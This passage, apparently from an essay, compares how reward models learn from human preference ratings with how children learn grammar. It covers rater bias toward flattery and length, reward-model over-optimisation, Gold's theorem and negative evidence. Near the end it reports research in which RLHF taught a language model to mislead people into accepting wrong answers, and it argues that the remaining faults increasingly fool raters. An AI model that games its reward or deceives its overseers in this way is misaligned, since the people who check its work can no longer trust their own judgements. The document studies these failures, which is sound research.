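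Adding raters reduces random errors but can make errors from a shared bias more common. Suppose raters are right 84% of the time on most pairs, but on one pair in ten a flattering answer misleads them, so that they are right only 16% of the time. Two raters still agree 73% of the time on either kind of pair, so the agreement rate doesn't reveal the problem. Taking the majority of nine raters raises accuracy on the ordinary pairs to 99% and lowers it on the flattering ones to 1%.

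Some of these biases are easy to spot once someone looks. Bai and colleagues told their crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful, but they often preferred answers containing web addresses that didn't work, presumably because few of the crowdworkers clicked on the links.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) measured how often raters preferred flattering answers in three data sets. A language model graded how far each answer agreed with or validated the user. When two answers had different grades, raters chose the more validating one about 59% of the time in both Anthropic's HH-RLHF data and votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare chatbots. The figure was 52% in Community Alignment, whose raters came from five countries.

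A preference for validating answers isn't necessarily a mistake, since the user may be right. It was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, such as when users made correct factual claims. When the user was wrong, the results differed between data sets. For invalid moral or interpersonal claims in Chatbot Arena, the more validating answer's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 23.4 percentage points, counting ties. In Community Alignment, the more validating answer lost slightly more often than it won.

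The evidence doesn't support the claim that raters generally reward flattery. But a reward model might still learn to reward agreement from cases where the user is right, then also reward it where the user is wrong. More ratings wouldn't necessarily prevent this. The HH-RLHF sample has about 11,000 pairs in which one answer was more validating, enough to estimate the 59% figure to within a percentage point, so a model can already learn that tendency quite precisely.

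Raters may also share a preference for longer answers. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, trained ten models on HH-RLHF, and none scored above 0.74 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best score rose to 0.84 when they added four simple features: the answer's length, its toxicity, whether it was a refusal, and its similarity to the prompt. Some of what looked like noise was therefore predictable, but the result doesn't isolate the effect of length, and raters may have had good reasons to favour some refusals.

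Even random error can mislead if it affects some pairs more than others. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models a rater's choice as

log-odds of choosing y over y′ = default + attention × true difference in value

The default here is any pull towards one answer that is unrelated to its value, such as a familiar format. A 50–50 split can mean that two answers are equally good, or that one is much better in a way raters rarely notice. Bradley–Terry training gives the two answers similar scores in both cases. If raters notice the difference half as often, it takes roughly four times as many labels to find out which answer is better.

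In one of Xing's examples, A is better than B, and B is better than C. Raters choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time, and B over C 88% of the time, because the flaw in C is easy to see next to B. The majority is right about each pair, but the best-fitting reward model scores B above A. Xing found a milder inconsistency in 15,001 Chatbot Arena votes. It was more than chance would explain, but it worsened the fit of the best set of scores by only about 0.003 bits per comparison. Differences between voters or prompts could also have caused it.

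### Whether reward models regularise as children do

Children can learn a consistent language from inconsistent speakers. Hudson Kam and Newport (2009), in *Getting it right by getting it wrong*, describe a deaf boy, Simon, who learned American Sign Language only from his parents. They had learned it late and often used its grammatical forms inconsistently. Simon used his parents' most frequent forms almost every time. For vehicles, his parents usually made a handshape that is not typical of the language, and Simon used that one consistently too.

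Linguists call it regularisation when learners replace unpredictable variation with a regular pattern. In experiments for *Regularizing Unpredictable Variation* (Hudson Kam and Newport, 2005), adults and children aged five to seven learned an invented language in which one grammatical feature varied unpredictably. The adults reproduced the variation, while many of the children regularised it. In experiments from 2009, adults also regularised when many forms competed, while children almost always regularised.

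A similar difference between children and adults appears outside language. If one light flashes 70% of the time and another 30%, adults guessing the next flash tend to pick the first light about 70% of the time. This is called probability matching, and it makes them right 58% of the time. Always picking the first light would make them right 70% of the time, and young children are more likely than adults to come close to doing this.

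A reward model's scores resemble the adults' guesses. If 70% of raters choose answer A over answer B, Bradley–Terry training pushes the score gap toward 0.85, which corresponds to a 70% predicted chance that a rater will choose A. Bai and colleagues found that the predictions of models trained on helpfulness ratings closely matched the raters' choices, though models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness were slightly underconfident.

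The regularising happens when developers use the scores. A procedure that keeps the highest-scoring answer will keep A every time. In the standard formula for reinforcement learning, β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model. If A and the other answer start out equally likely, they end up at 70% and 30% when β is 1, but A's share rises to almost 99% when β is 0.2. Bai and colleagues used a penalty strength of 0.001.

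A reward model can also be more reliable than the people whose ratings trained it, because it combines many of their judgements. On about 320 comparisons, Anthropic's largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. For this reason, *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* sets the limit too low when it treats the experts' 71.4% agreement as a practical upper bound for a model's accuracy. If each expert is right 83% of the time and their errors are independent, two experts would agree about 72% of the time, but a perfect model would match a single expert's label 83% of the time.

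Regularisation favours whatever is most common, which helps when errors are random. When the majority is wrong, it makes the error more consistent, as it did with Simon's handshape. If raters usually prefer flattery, even slightly, training a reward model on their ratings could produce a chatbot that nearly always flatters.

The causes of regularisation may also differ. The review *Language learning, language use and the evolution of linguistic variation* treats why children regularise more than adults as an open question, and doubts that limited memory is the main reason. In a reward model's case, the cause is the developer's decision to search for high scores. Another review, *Simplicity and Specificity in Language*, notes that both children and adults learn variation relatively well when the context predicts it. A reward model could likewise learn raters' different standards, but only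 if its input shows which standard applies.

### What the form of the label adds

Many data sets record how strongly a rater prefers an answer, which helps show which labels to trust. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated 73.9% of the choices they had labeled "much better", but only 58.6% of those they had labeled "slightly better". By the formula above, a "much better" label carries about three times as much information as a "slightly better" one, though the percentages come from only 46 and 29 comparisons. Bai and colleagues used strength only to drop the weakest preferences, and weighted the rest equally.

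Ratings of preference strength also depend on who gives them. In HelpSteer3-Preference, raters from one supplier mostly gave clear preferences, while raters from another more often said an answer was only slightly better. Wang and colleagues suggest that the suppliers may have trained their raters differently, or that the second supplier's prompts were easier and led to answers of more similar quality.

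The time a rater takes to choose may also indicate how strong the preference is. Xing analysed an experiment in which 25 people made a total of 31,854 judgements about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. Each choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer but only 0.0001 bits about how much closer it was. The response time carried 0.035 bits about how much closer it was, because people took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Judging angles is much simpler than judging essays, so the result may not apply to essays. *ResponseRank* (2025) studies preference strength using MultiPref, a data set of 10,461 comparisons that records both the time spent and whether a preference was clear or slight.

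A numerical rating can show that both answers are good or that both are bad, which a pairwise rating can't. But people use rating scales differently. In a study of aesthetic judgements, *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), raters' average scores on a 5-point scale ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of scores at either extreme ranged from 10% to 81%. Raters in the same study agreed more closely on pairwise choices than on scores. Checking can make scores more consistent. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), agreement on helpfulness scores (kappa) rose from 0.47 to 0.71 after at least two people had reviewed each rating.

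Developers can also split one question into several. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), raters agreed 61.65% of the time when they gave a single overall preference, but 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety when they judged the two separately. By the formula above, the two separate labels together carry about 0.55 bits, compared with 0.18 for the overall one. They also show when helpfulness and safety favour different answers, which a single preference can't show.

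Written reasons give more information, because raters can use them to name a feature that nobody had thought to ask about. Raters for HelpSteer3-Preference explained each choice in one or two sentences. But reasons can be wrong too, and standard Bradley–Terry training doesn't use them.

### A limit that remains without noise

Pairwise ratings can be insufficient even if they are unlimited and free of errors. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) prove this in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* for a simplified account of language-model training after pretraining. The model has a fixed set of strategies for answering questions, and further training only teaches it which to use when. There are far more questions than strategies, and the model can't tell all the questions apart, so it has to treat many of them alike.

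Each answer has a value, and the aim is to make the average value as high as possible. For any question and any two strategies, the developer can find out which answer has the higher value, but not how much higher. An example with two strategies shows why this matters. Suppose the model can't distinguish three equally common questions, and has to answer them all directly or all carefully:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Total value |
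|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1, direct | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| Case 1, careful | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| Case 2, direct | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| Case 2, careful | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 |

In both cases, raters prefer the direct answer to the first two questions and the careful answer to the third. No training method can use these ratings to distinguish the cases, but the careful strategy is better in case 1 and the direct one is better in case 2.

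Zhao and colleagues prove that for any pretrained model and any training method, some assignment of values makes the result much worse than the best the model could have achieved. The ratio between the two is at least on the order of √m, where m is the number of strategies. This holds even if the raters agree about everything, because the conflict is between questions that the model can't distinguish. Siththaranjan and colleagues' similar result about average benefit depended on people wanting different things.

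Noise in the ratings can help. If raters follow the usual Bradley–Terry formula, they choose the better answer more consistently when the gap in value is large, so the developer can estimate the gap from the proportion of votes. But the developer has to know how consistency depends on value, which will be hard if Xing is right that it also depends on attention. Zhao and colleagues show that noise doesn't help at all under another version of the formula, in which the chance of choosing an answer is its value divided by the sum of the two values. Raters then choose an answer worth 0.9 over one worth 0.3 exactly as often as they choose one worth 0.09 over one worth 0.03, so the developer can infer the ratio of the values but not the size of the gap. In this version, the bound grows in proportion to m.

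They suggest that this limit matters in practice for backtracking, where a model rechecks its work and changes course. Backtracking is often unnecessary, but it can prevent serious mistakes on some questions. For each of 50 reasoning questions, they paired a correct answer that backtracked with a correct answer that didn't. A language model standing in for a rater preferred the direct answer in a substantial majority of cases. Human raters might choose differently, and developers don't have to rely on such preferences where a program can check the final answer.

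The proof is closer to a strict poverty-of-the-stimulus argument than arguments about noise or the number of ratings are, because no set of pairwise ratings, even without noise, could contain the missing information. But it is a worst-case result. It shows that there are standards for which any training method would fail, not that people hold such standards. It also depends on the model's limits, since a model that could recognise the third question could learn from the ratings to answer that one carefully.

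A small number of numerical ratings would also largely remove the problem. Zhao and colleagues cite a voting method that keeps the loss within a constant factor and needs a number of these ratings that grows only with the square of the logarithm of m. The ratings would have to track real value, though, and raters whose average scores range from 2.30 to 3.65 on the same scale would need careful calibration first.

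## Correction and negative evidence

Counting the sentences children hear can't show how they avoid rules that are too broad. One such rule is that English speakers can front either auxiliary, which allows everything English allows and some things it doesn't. If a rule were too narrow, someone would eventually say a sentence it forbids. But no correct sentence can contradict a rule that is too broad, so the child needs some sign that a sentence is wrong. A reward model seems to get such a sign from every rating.

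### Gold's theorem

E. Mark Gold proved in 1967 that this problem can defeat any learner. *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science* (Johnson 2004) gives a short version of the proof, which a toy language can illustrate.

Suppose the only possible sentences are "good", "very good", "very very good" and so on. Either all of them are correct, or only those on some finite list are. A teacher reads out correct sentences in any order, with repeats allowed, and must eventually include every one. After each sentence, the learner guesses which sentences are correct. It succeeds if it eventually guesses correctly and never changes that guess.

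A learner could guess that the language contains only the sentences heard so far. This works for every finite language but fails if the language is infinite, because the guess is always too small. The learner could instead switch to guessing the infinite language after hearing, say, ten different sentences. But if the true language has only twelve sentences, the learner will never discover the mistake, because all twelve also belong to the infinite language.

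No cleverer strategy avoids this problem. The teacher can repeat "good" until the learner guesses that it is the only sentence, then add "very good" and repeat both until the learner guesses that the language contains only those two, and so on. If the learner never makes the expected guess at some stage, the teacher stays there forever and the learner fails on a finite language. Otherwise, the teacher eventually presents every sentence of the infinite language, but the learner never stops changing its guess.

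Now suppose the teacher reads out every possible sentence and labels each one correct or incorrect. The learner can always find the right language eventually by guessing the infinite language until the teacher labels a sentence incorrect. That label shows that the language is finite, so from then on the learner guesses the set of sentences labelled correct so far.

The difficulty comes from the set of languages the learner has to choose among, not from the complexity of any one language. Johnson notes that even an infinite set is easy to learn if no two of its languages share a sentence. A prior that excludes enough candidates can therefore substitute for correction, and some linguists have taken the theorem as evidence that children have such a prior.

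Johnson thinks the theorem supports much less than this. Gold's learner must succeed on every possible sequence of correct sentences, including bizarre ones no parent would produce, but it has unlimited time. A child only has to handle normal speech, and her grammar may only approximate her parents', but she has to finish within a few years. Neither task is just a harder version of the other, so the theorem doesn't prove that real children need either correction or an innate restriction.

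### Whether parents correct their children

Roger Brown and Camille Hanlon reported in 1970 that parents tend to respond to whether a child's sentence is true rather than whether it is grammatical. When a girl named Eve said of her mother "He a girl", her mother answered "That's right". Another girl, Sarah, said "There's the animal farmhouse", which is grammatical, but her mother objected because the building was a lighthouse. Lasnik and Lidz (2016), in *The Argument from the Poverty of the Stimulus*, still treat it as obvious that nobody explicitly corrects the errors that matter most to the argument.

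Parents do react to errors in less explicit ways. Chouinard and Clark (2003), in *Adult reformulations of child errors as negative evidence*, followed five children aged two to four, three learning English and two learning French. Adults often restated what they thought the child had meant, and they restated sentences with errors significantly more often than they repeated sentences without them. The rate was similar for errors of pronunciation, word form, word choice and sentence structure. Children often repeated the corrected part or said "yeah", and they objected when the adult had misunderstood them. So the children were paying attention, although repeating a correction doesn't show that a child has given up the rule behind the mistake.

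Nikolaus, Prévôt and Fourtassi's *Communicative Feedback in Response to Children's Grammatical Errors* (2023), a larger study of transcribed conversations, found a similar pattern. Caregivers were more likely to acknowledge an utterance if it was grammatical and to ask for clarification if it wasn't.

Marcus (1993), in *Negative evidence in language acquisition*, had already argued that such feedback is too weak. He calculated that a child would have to repeat a sentence word for word at least 85 times to be reasonably sure that it was ungrammatical. Suppose, for illustration, that parents say "Hm?" after 30% of ungrammatical sentences and 15% of grammatical ones. A child who starts from even odds would then need to repeat an ungrammatical sentence about 64 times on average to reach odds of 99 to 1 that it is ungrammatical. If the feedback came instead from raters who are right 84% of the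 time, four or five labels would be enough to reach the same odds.

But a child can combine evidence across sentences instead of judging each one separately. If she notices what tends to follow all her sentences with a missing subject, 64 different sentences can contribute to one conclusion. Marcus's other objection is harder to answer. He argues that no kind of noisy feedback reaches all children at all ages for all types of error. If children who don't get it still learn the grammar, it can't be necessary, even if it helps.

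Researchers can train a language model without feedback to see what happens, but they can't withhold feedback from children for years. Nikolaus and Fourtassi (2026), in *Modeling Children's Grammar Learning via Caregiver Feedback in Natural Conversations*, first trained language models on speech to children. They then built a reward model that learned to predict whether a caregiver would ask for clarification after a given utterance, as Fourtassi (2026) explains in *Learning Grammar from Caregiver Feedback*. In a typical case, a child says "Need some milk", the caregiver says "Hm?" and the child tries again with "I need some milk".

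Reinforcement learning against this reward model made the language models' utterances more grammatical. It didn't improve their scores on difficult grammar tests, though Nikolaus and Fourtassi showed that other kinds of feedback could, in principle, raise them. Part of the reason may be that the tests don't match the errors children make. Fourtassi reports that at least 40% of those errors leave out a required element, whereas the tests contrast sentences such as "The dogs in the park are jumping" and "The dog in the park are jumping". Because this kind of feedback corrects mistakes that the learner makes and the listener reacts to, it may do little for a rule that the learner rarely has occasion to break.

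### Learning from what nobody says

Children may also learn from never hearing a construction, because people would presumably use it now and then if it were allowed. Its absence is a form of indirect negative evidence. Lasnik and Lidz explain how this works for a learner that compares probabilities. Suppose a narrow grammar allows 100 sentences, and a broad one allows those plus 25 more. If speakers choose at random among the sentences their grammar allows, each of the shared 100 has a probability of 1/100 under the narrow grammar and 1/125 under the broad one. Each one the learner hears multiplies the odds in favour of the narrow grammar by 1.25, so 20 of them multiply the odds by about 87.

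Johnson notes that Gold's theorem applies to every learner, including one who uses such evidence. The two results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about the speaker. Gold's teacher can mislead a learner who treats missing sentences as informative by deliberately holding back correct ones, which parents presumably don't do.

Lasnik and Lidz describe a Russian rule that children may learn in this way. In English, "he" can refer to the turtle in "While he danced, the Ninja Turtle ate pizza". Russian doesn't allow this with *poka*, its word for "while". Russian three-year-olds seemed not to know the rule, but five-year-olds did. The rule can't be universal, since English lacks it, and parents probably don't teach it. But the child must be able to represent both grammars to compare them, so this kind of learning still depends on a prior.

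Reward models lack this source of evidence. Standard training penalises errors only on pairs in the data, so the absence of a type of answer doesn't lower its score. It shouldn't, since an answer may be missing because no chatbot wrote it, rather than because people dislike it. In pretraining, by contrast, a language model learns to predict the next word and so gives low probability to text unlike anything it has read. During reinforcement learning, the usual penalty for drifting from the original model restores some of this evidence, because it counts against answers that model would rarely have written. However, the penalty counts against unusual good answers as much as unusual bad ones.

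### What a rejected answer shows

Ratings have a clear advantage over the speech a child hears because they include direct negative evidence, which children seldom get. If a developer trained a model only on good answers, the rule "prefer anything that sounds confident" might fit all of them. One pair in which the rater prefers a hesitant, correct answer to a confident, wrong one is evidence against that rule.

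Two groups have drawn encouraging conclusions from Gold's framework. In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) replace the set of correct sentences with the set of true statements, and ask whether a detector can work out if a language model ever produces a statement outside that set. They prove that doing this from true statements alone is as hard as Gold's original task, and so is usually impossible, but that a detector can always succeed if it also sees false statements labeled as false. In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) prove a similar result about generating text. A model that only repeats one true sentence makes no false statements but is of little use, so they consider whether a model can produce the full range of valid outputs. For most sets of candidate languages,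 no method that learns from valid examples alone can do this without also producing invalid outputs, but it becomes possible with invalid examples as well. Both groups suggest that this helps explain the value of human feedback after pretraining.

The proofs assume far more than ratings provide. With labels, a detector can assume that the model makes no false statements until one of the model's possible outputs appears labeled "false". This works because, in the proof, every possible statement eventually appears with a correct label. A developer has only tens of thousands of ratings, and some of them are mistaken.

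A comparative rating shows which answer a rater prefers, but not whether either answer is acceptable. Suppose someone asks how much of a medicine to take, and both answers recommend a dangerous dose. The rater picks the less dangerous one, and training raises its score relative to the other. If both answers are accurate but one is better written, training lowers the other's relative score even though it is a good answer. The scores can therefore rank all the answers correctly without showing which ones are acceptable. A developer can partly fix this by including "I don't know" among the answers. If raters prefer it to both doses, the model can learn that both are worse than no answer.

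Raters also reject an answer as a whole. When a parent replaces "Need some milk" with "You need some milk", the difference between the two sentences shows the child where the error was. Two chatbot answers may differ in many places, so a rater's choice between them doesn't show which difference led to the rejection.

Rejected answers are also limited as negative evidence because they may not correct the reward model's own mistakes. A parent's reformulation responds to something that particular child got wrong, but the rejected answers in a data set are the mistakes of whichever chatbot wrote them. The reward model's mistakes are the answers it scores too high or too low. Ratings of a crude early chatbot mostly train a reward model to reject crude errors, and include few of the polished errors that a better chatbot makes.

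### Searching for a fixed model's mistakes

Once training ends, the reward model gets no more evidence. If it overrates a new kind of answer, it will keep doing so, because its weights are fixed and no rater sees its scores. By contrast, a child who has learned too broad a grammatical rule keeps talking and getting reactions from other people.

Bad answers that are rare in the training data can become more common when a reward model is used to select answers. Suppose a chatbot gives a peculiar kind of bad answer once in 100,000 times, and the reward model scores it 3 points above ordinary answers, which all score the same. A data set of 50,000 pairs would contain about one example. If a developer generates 16 answers to each prompt and keeps the highest-scoring one, the peculiar answer will be chosen for about one prompt in 6,000.

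Errors in the reward model have a larger effect under reinforcement learning. By the standard formula, with a penalty strength β of 0.2, a 3-point advantage multiplies the odds of the peculiar answer by e^(3/0.2), or about 3.3 million. That answer would then make up 97% of the chatbot's output. In practice, training can reinforce only the answers the chatbot generates, and a short run might never produce this one. But training can also move toward such an answer gradually, if each small step raises the score.

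Stiennon and colleagues saw over-optimisation in their 2020 work on summaries. When they optimised lightly against their reward model, people liked the summaries better. As they optimised harder, people liked them less, and eventually the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with people's preferences.

Measuring the effect in detail would have taken an enormous number of human judgements, so Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton replaced the humans with a reward model of 6 billion parameters. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), they called it the gold model and treated it as the true standard. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller reward models on those labels, optimised a chatbot's answers against each one, and checked the results with the gold model.

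The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. When the researchers kept the best of n answers, a simple formula fitted the gain in gold score:

gain = d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the selected answers and the original ones, so it measures how far selection has moved the output. The constants α and β depend on the reward model, and this β is not the penalty strength above. For the best of n answers, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

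If α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the best of 16 answers gains 0.90 points. The gain peaks at 1.00 when n is about 148 and falls to 0.81 by n = 10,000, where the developer generates over 600 times as many answers as with n = 16 and gets a worse result. The formula that fitted reinforcement learning was d(α − β log d), with different constants, and it also rises and then falls.

Larger reward models led to higher peak gold scores. More labels generally helped too, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 labels hardly beat guessing. Penalizing the chatbot for drifting from the original model had much the same effect as stopping training early, and didn't improve the gold score it reached at a given distance from that model.

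The reward models in this experiment learned from the gold model's labels, so by design the labels contained no mistakes. The fall in the gold score measures how badly a reward model extrapolates from correct labels. It does not include any harm from human raters' errors.

Over-optimisation also sets in at different points in different setups. The judge in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, for example, was still reliable at the end of its 100-step run.

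### Fresh ratings in repeated rounds

The obvious remedy is to have people rate the answers that the reward model scores highly. The developer trains a chatbot against the reward model, collects ratings of the chatbot's new answers, retrains the reward model on the old and new ratings together, and repeats. This gives the reward model feedback on its own mistakes, which is closer to what a child gets from a parent.

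In the example above, the peculiar answer appeared about once in the original 50,000 pairs. After reinforcement learning it makes up 97% of the output, so raters can hardly miss it. But if the developer draws both answers in each pair from the new chatbot, about 94% of the pairs will compare two peculiar answers. Those ratings show which peculiar answers are better than others, but not whether peculiar answers in general are worse than ordinary ones. Only about 58 of 1,000 pairs would be deciding pairs. If the developer instead pairs each new answer with one from the original chatbot, nearly all 1,000 would be deciding pairs.

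Developers can also choose which answers to send to raters. Reward models trained on the same ratings often score new answers differently, and when the scores differ widely, at least one of the models is wrong. Sending those answers to raters can help correct such mistakes, but it won't find the mistakes that all the models share.

Bai and colleagues tried repeated rounds at Anthropic in 2022, updating the reward model and the chatbot about once a week. To check that the benefit didn't come simply from more data, they compared two chatbots trained with equal numbers of ratings, about 44,000 each. One set of ratings covered only answers from early models, and the other also covered answers from later ones. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the chatbot trained with the second set.

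Lorenz Wolf, Robert Kirk and Mirco Musolesi studied the process more systematically in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), using simulated raters. Over-optimisation tended to shrink from round to round as the reward models came closer to the simulated raters' standard, though each round helped less than the one before. Starting each round from the original chatbot was reliable but limited how much training could change it. Chatbots trained from other starting points, such as the previous round's version, often failed to recover from over-optimisation in an early round. So retraining the reward model doesn't automatically undo what the chatbot has already learned from the faulty one.

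Repeated rounds of rating work well for errors that raters recognise when they see them. Even these errors get corrected late, because a rare fault becomes common enough to rate only after training has amplified it. If the developer releases the chatbot between rounds, users may encounter the fault before raters do.

Neither experiment could show what happens to errors that raters don't recognise. Bai and colleagues relied on crowdworkers both to supply the ratings and to judge the result, and the 2025 experiment used simulated raters whose ratings were correct by definition. In the robotic hand task, another thousand ratings from the same camera angle would have wrongly confirmed that the hand was grasping the object. More ratings make such an error worse because each round adds evidence for it. Over repeated rounds, raters remove the faults they can see while the search for high scores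 continues, so the faults that remain among the top-scoring answers are increasingly the ones that fool people.

Jiaxin Wen, Ruiqi Zhong and colleagues found signs of this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They gave people a few minutes to judge answers to reading-comprehension questions and programming problems whose correct answers the researchers knew. Reinforcement learning made the language model better at convincing people its answers were correct, but not better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on the reading questions and 18.3% on the programming problems.

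To correct such errors, the developer has to change what raters can see, for example by adding a second camera for the robotic hand. Running a program against a thorough set of tests exposes many faults that a few minutes of reading would miss. An essay or medical advice may have no equivalent test, in which case more ratings only train the reward model to predict the raters' mistake more accurately.

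## What a bias would need in order to fill the gap

A reward model scores every answer it receives, including answers unlike any that raters compared. The ratings don't determine the scores of those unfamiliar answers, so the model's prior does. Both sides of the grammar debate accept that children also have some prior, and disagree only about what it contains. For a reward model, whether the prior favours what people want matters more than how much it contains, because a prior can contain a great deal and still favour the wrong rule.

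### What a successful network would show

*Connectionism and Three Levels of Nativism* (Ramsey and Stich, 1990) argues that a neural network that learned grammar from as much speech as a child hears would fall far short of proving that children could be what Laurence and Margolis call empiricist learners, with no innate bias specific to language. The paper's reason is that "nativism" covers three claims of different strength.

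Minimal nativism, the weakest form of nativism, holds that the learner strongly favours some grammars over others that fit its data. Ramsey and Stich think no network could refute this. Even if a network learned English from a child's data, countless other networks would fit the same data but judge new sentences differently, so the training method must favour some of these networks over the rest.

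Anti-empiricism is the further claim that the bias goes beyond the preference for simple theories that any scientist has. Chomsky's test for this is to imagine a competent scientist who gets the same data as the child and can analyse it however she likes. She isn't allowed to learn the language, because she could then consult her own sense of what sounds right. If two equally simple grammars agree on the data but disagree elsewhere, she has no way to choose between them, so a child who reliably chooses the correct one must have something she lacks. One proposed example, which Pullum and Scholz questioned, is the rule that "one" can replace several words.

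The strongest claim, rationalism, is that the bias is specific to language. A network that learned language without being designed for it could count against this claim if the same kind of network also mastered unrelated subjects. If networks learned language only when their builders had tailored them to it, their success would not count against rationalism.

If a reward model learned the intended standard from ratings that also fit other standards, that would likewise show only that it had a helpful bias. Showing that the bias was more than a preference for simplicity would require equally simple reward models that agree on the ratings but disagree on new answers. The 25 reward models that Eisenstein and colleagues trained come close, since they shared a design and were almost equally accurate on held-out ratings. But the argument also requires learners that reliably learn the right rule,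 and those 25 often disagreed about which new answer was best.

### Where a pretrained model belongs

Pretraining gives a reward model roughly the kind of prior information that Chomsky's scientist lacks. Before the first rating, the network has already trained on product reviews, marked essays and complaints about experts who sounded too sure. These texts contain many human judgements about what is good.

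The resulting biases are in place before the ratings start, but that doesn't make them innate. Laurence and Margolis point out that newborns respond to a story their mothers read aloud repeatedly in the last six weeks of pregnancy, and that two-day-olds prefer their mother's language. The babies have these preferences at or very soon after birth, but they probably learned them in the womb.

The philosopher Fiona Cowie uses the term "enlightened empiricism" for the view that learners need a bias specific to language but acquire it by learning. Laurence and Margolis reply with what Cowie calls the iterated argument. A child can learn this bias only from the speech around her. If that speech is too poor for her to learn one rule of English, it is surely too poor for her to learn principles that hold for all languages.

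This reply is much weaker against a pretrained reward model, because pretraining uses different data from the ratings and far more of it. But human text also fits many ideas of what makes a good answer, so we still have to explain why pretraining would make a network favour the useful ones.

Whether a reward model is an empiricist learner therefore depends on which stage of training we count as the start of learning. It already has biases about what people value when it receives its first rating, so it isn't an empiricist learner at that point. It is much closer to being one at the start of pretraining, when its weights are random. The argument for a helpful prior applies to the rating stage, so even if it succeeds, it doesn't show that anyone built human standards into the network.

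### Three requirements

To fill the gap, a bias has to rank the intended standard above the rivals that also fit the ratings. It has to be strong enough to determine the verdict when the ratings don't, but ratings that contradict it must be able to override it.

Suppose raters compared answers of up to 400 words and usually preferred the longer, more confident one, which was usually also more accurate. A chatbot in training then produces a 3,000-word answer that is wrong and expresses no doubt. The ratings don't show whether raters' preference for length and confidence continues beyond 400 words, levels off or reverses.

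The earlier two-feature model can be adapted to this case:

score = w_a × accuracy + w_s × style

Style here combines length and confidence, which rise together in the training pairs. As before, the ordinary ratings require only that the two weights add up to 2, and the developer wants all of that weight on accuracy. The prior is a penalty that training tries to keep small while it fits the ratings:

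penalty = c × (w_a² + k × w_s²)

The number k is how much more heavily the prior penalises weight on style than weight on accuracy, and c sets the size of the whole penalty. Among weights that add up to 2, the penalty is smallest when w_s = 2/(1 + k). The table shows how often the model would predict that people choose a plain answer over a stylish one that is two units less accurate:

| k | w_a | w_s | Stylish answer 1 unit ahead in style | 6 units ahead | 20 units ahead |
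|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 31% | under 1% | under 1% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 73% | 2% | under 1% |
| 4 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 94% | 69% | under 1% |
| 19 | 1.9 | 0.1 | 98% | 96% | 86% |

With k at 0.25, the prior ranks the standards in the wrong order. A real network could easily have such a bias, because length is far easier to compute than accuracy. With k at 4, the order is right and the model handles mildly unusual answers well, but the bias is too weak for extreme ones. The further an answer lies outside the range of the ratings, the stronger the bias has to be. Reinforcement learning makes this worse, because any weight left on style rewards the chatbot for giving answers further outside that range.

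Now suppose the developer was wrong about the users, and they are nervous beginners who value thorough, assured answers for their own sake. The correct weights are then 1 and 1. The developer collects 100 more pairs, each with two equally accurate answers one unit apart in style, and people choose the more stylish answer 73 times. If k is 19 and c is 0.05, the weight on style rises from 0.1 to 0.91. If c is 5, it rises only to 0.19, and reaching 0.91 would take about 10,000 such pairs.

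Before those pairs were added, both values of c gave the same weights, because even a tiny penalty determines the choice of standard when the ratings leave it completely open. So a prior can settle that choice and still be easy to override with new ratings, provided it clearly favors one standard and the overall penalty is small. But misleading ratings can also override it easily. If the 73 choices came from raters who mistook confidence for knowledge, the model would move just as far in the wrong direction.

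### Why languages suit their learners

A learner's bias is unlikely to favour the right standard, out of all those that fit, by chance. For grammar there is a good explanation of why it would. In *Language as shaped by the brain*, Christiansen and Chater (2008) argue that a child learning a language only has to give the same answer as everybody else. The adults around her were once children with the same biases, so her first guess is likely to be the one they made. Christiansen and Chater therefore reject the usual picture of language learning, which they compare to an unfair quiz show where the child must guess the correct answer from too little information.

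Christiansen and Chater also argue that languages change over generations to suit the people who learn and use them. For example, English speakers usually put long phrases after short ones. They prefer "John found under his bed the book he had not been able to locate for over two months" to a version that ends with "under his bed". Japanese speakers tend to put the long phrase first. Each preference puts less strain on memory, given how the language arranges its sentences. A memory limit that is not specific to language can thus shape a language.

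They use this idea to argue against Chomsky's view that people have an innate universal grammar. They think such a grammar could not have evolved, because languages change much faster than genes. In a commentary printed with the article, Clark Barrett, Willem Frankenhuis and Andreas Wilke object that organisms often adapt to fast-changing targets, as immune systems do to parasites, and expect that genes and languages shaped each other. On either account, the learner and the language would end up suited to each other.

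Children may even create the match themselves. Laurence and Margolis describe children who grow up hearing a pidgin, a makeshift mixture of several languages with little fixed grammar. The children turn it into a creole, a new language with a full grammar, apparently within one generation. Their bias persisted despite what they heard, but it caused no lasting error because the grammar they came to share became the language's grammar.

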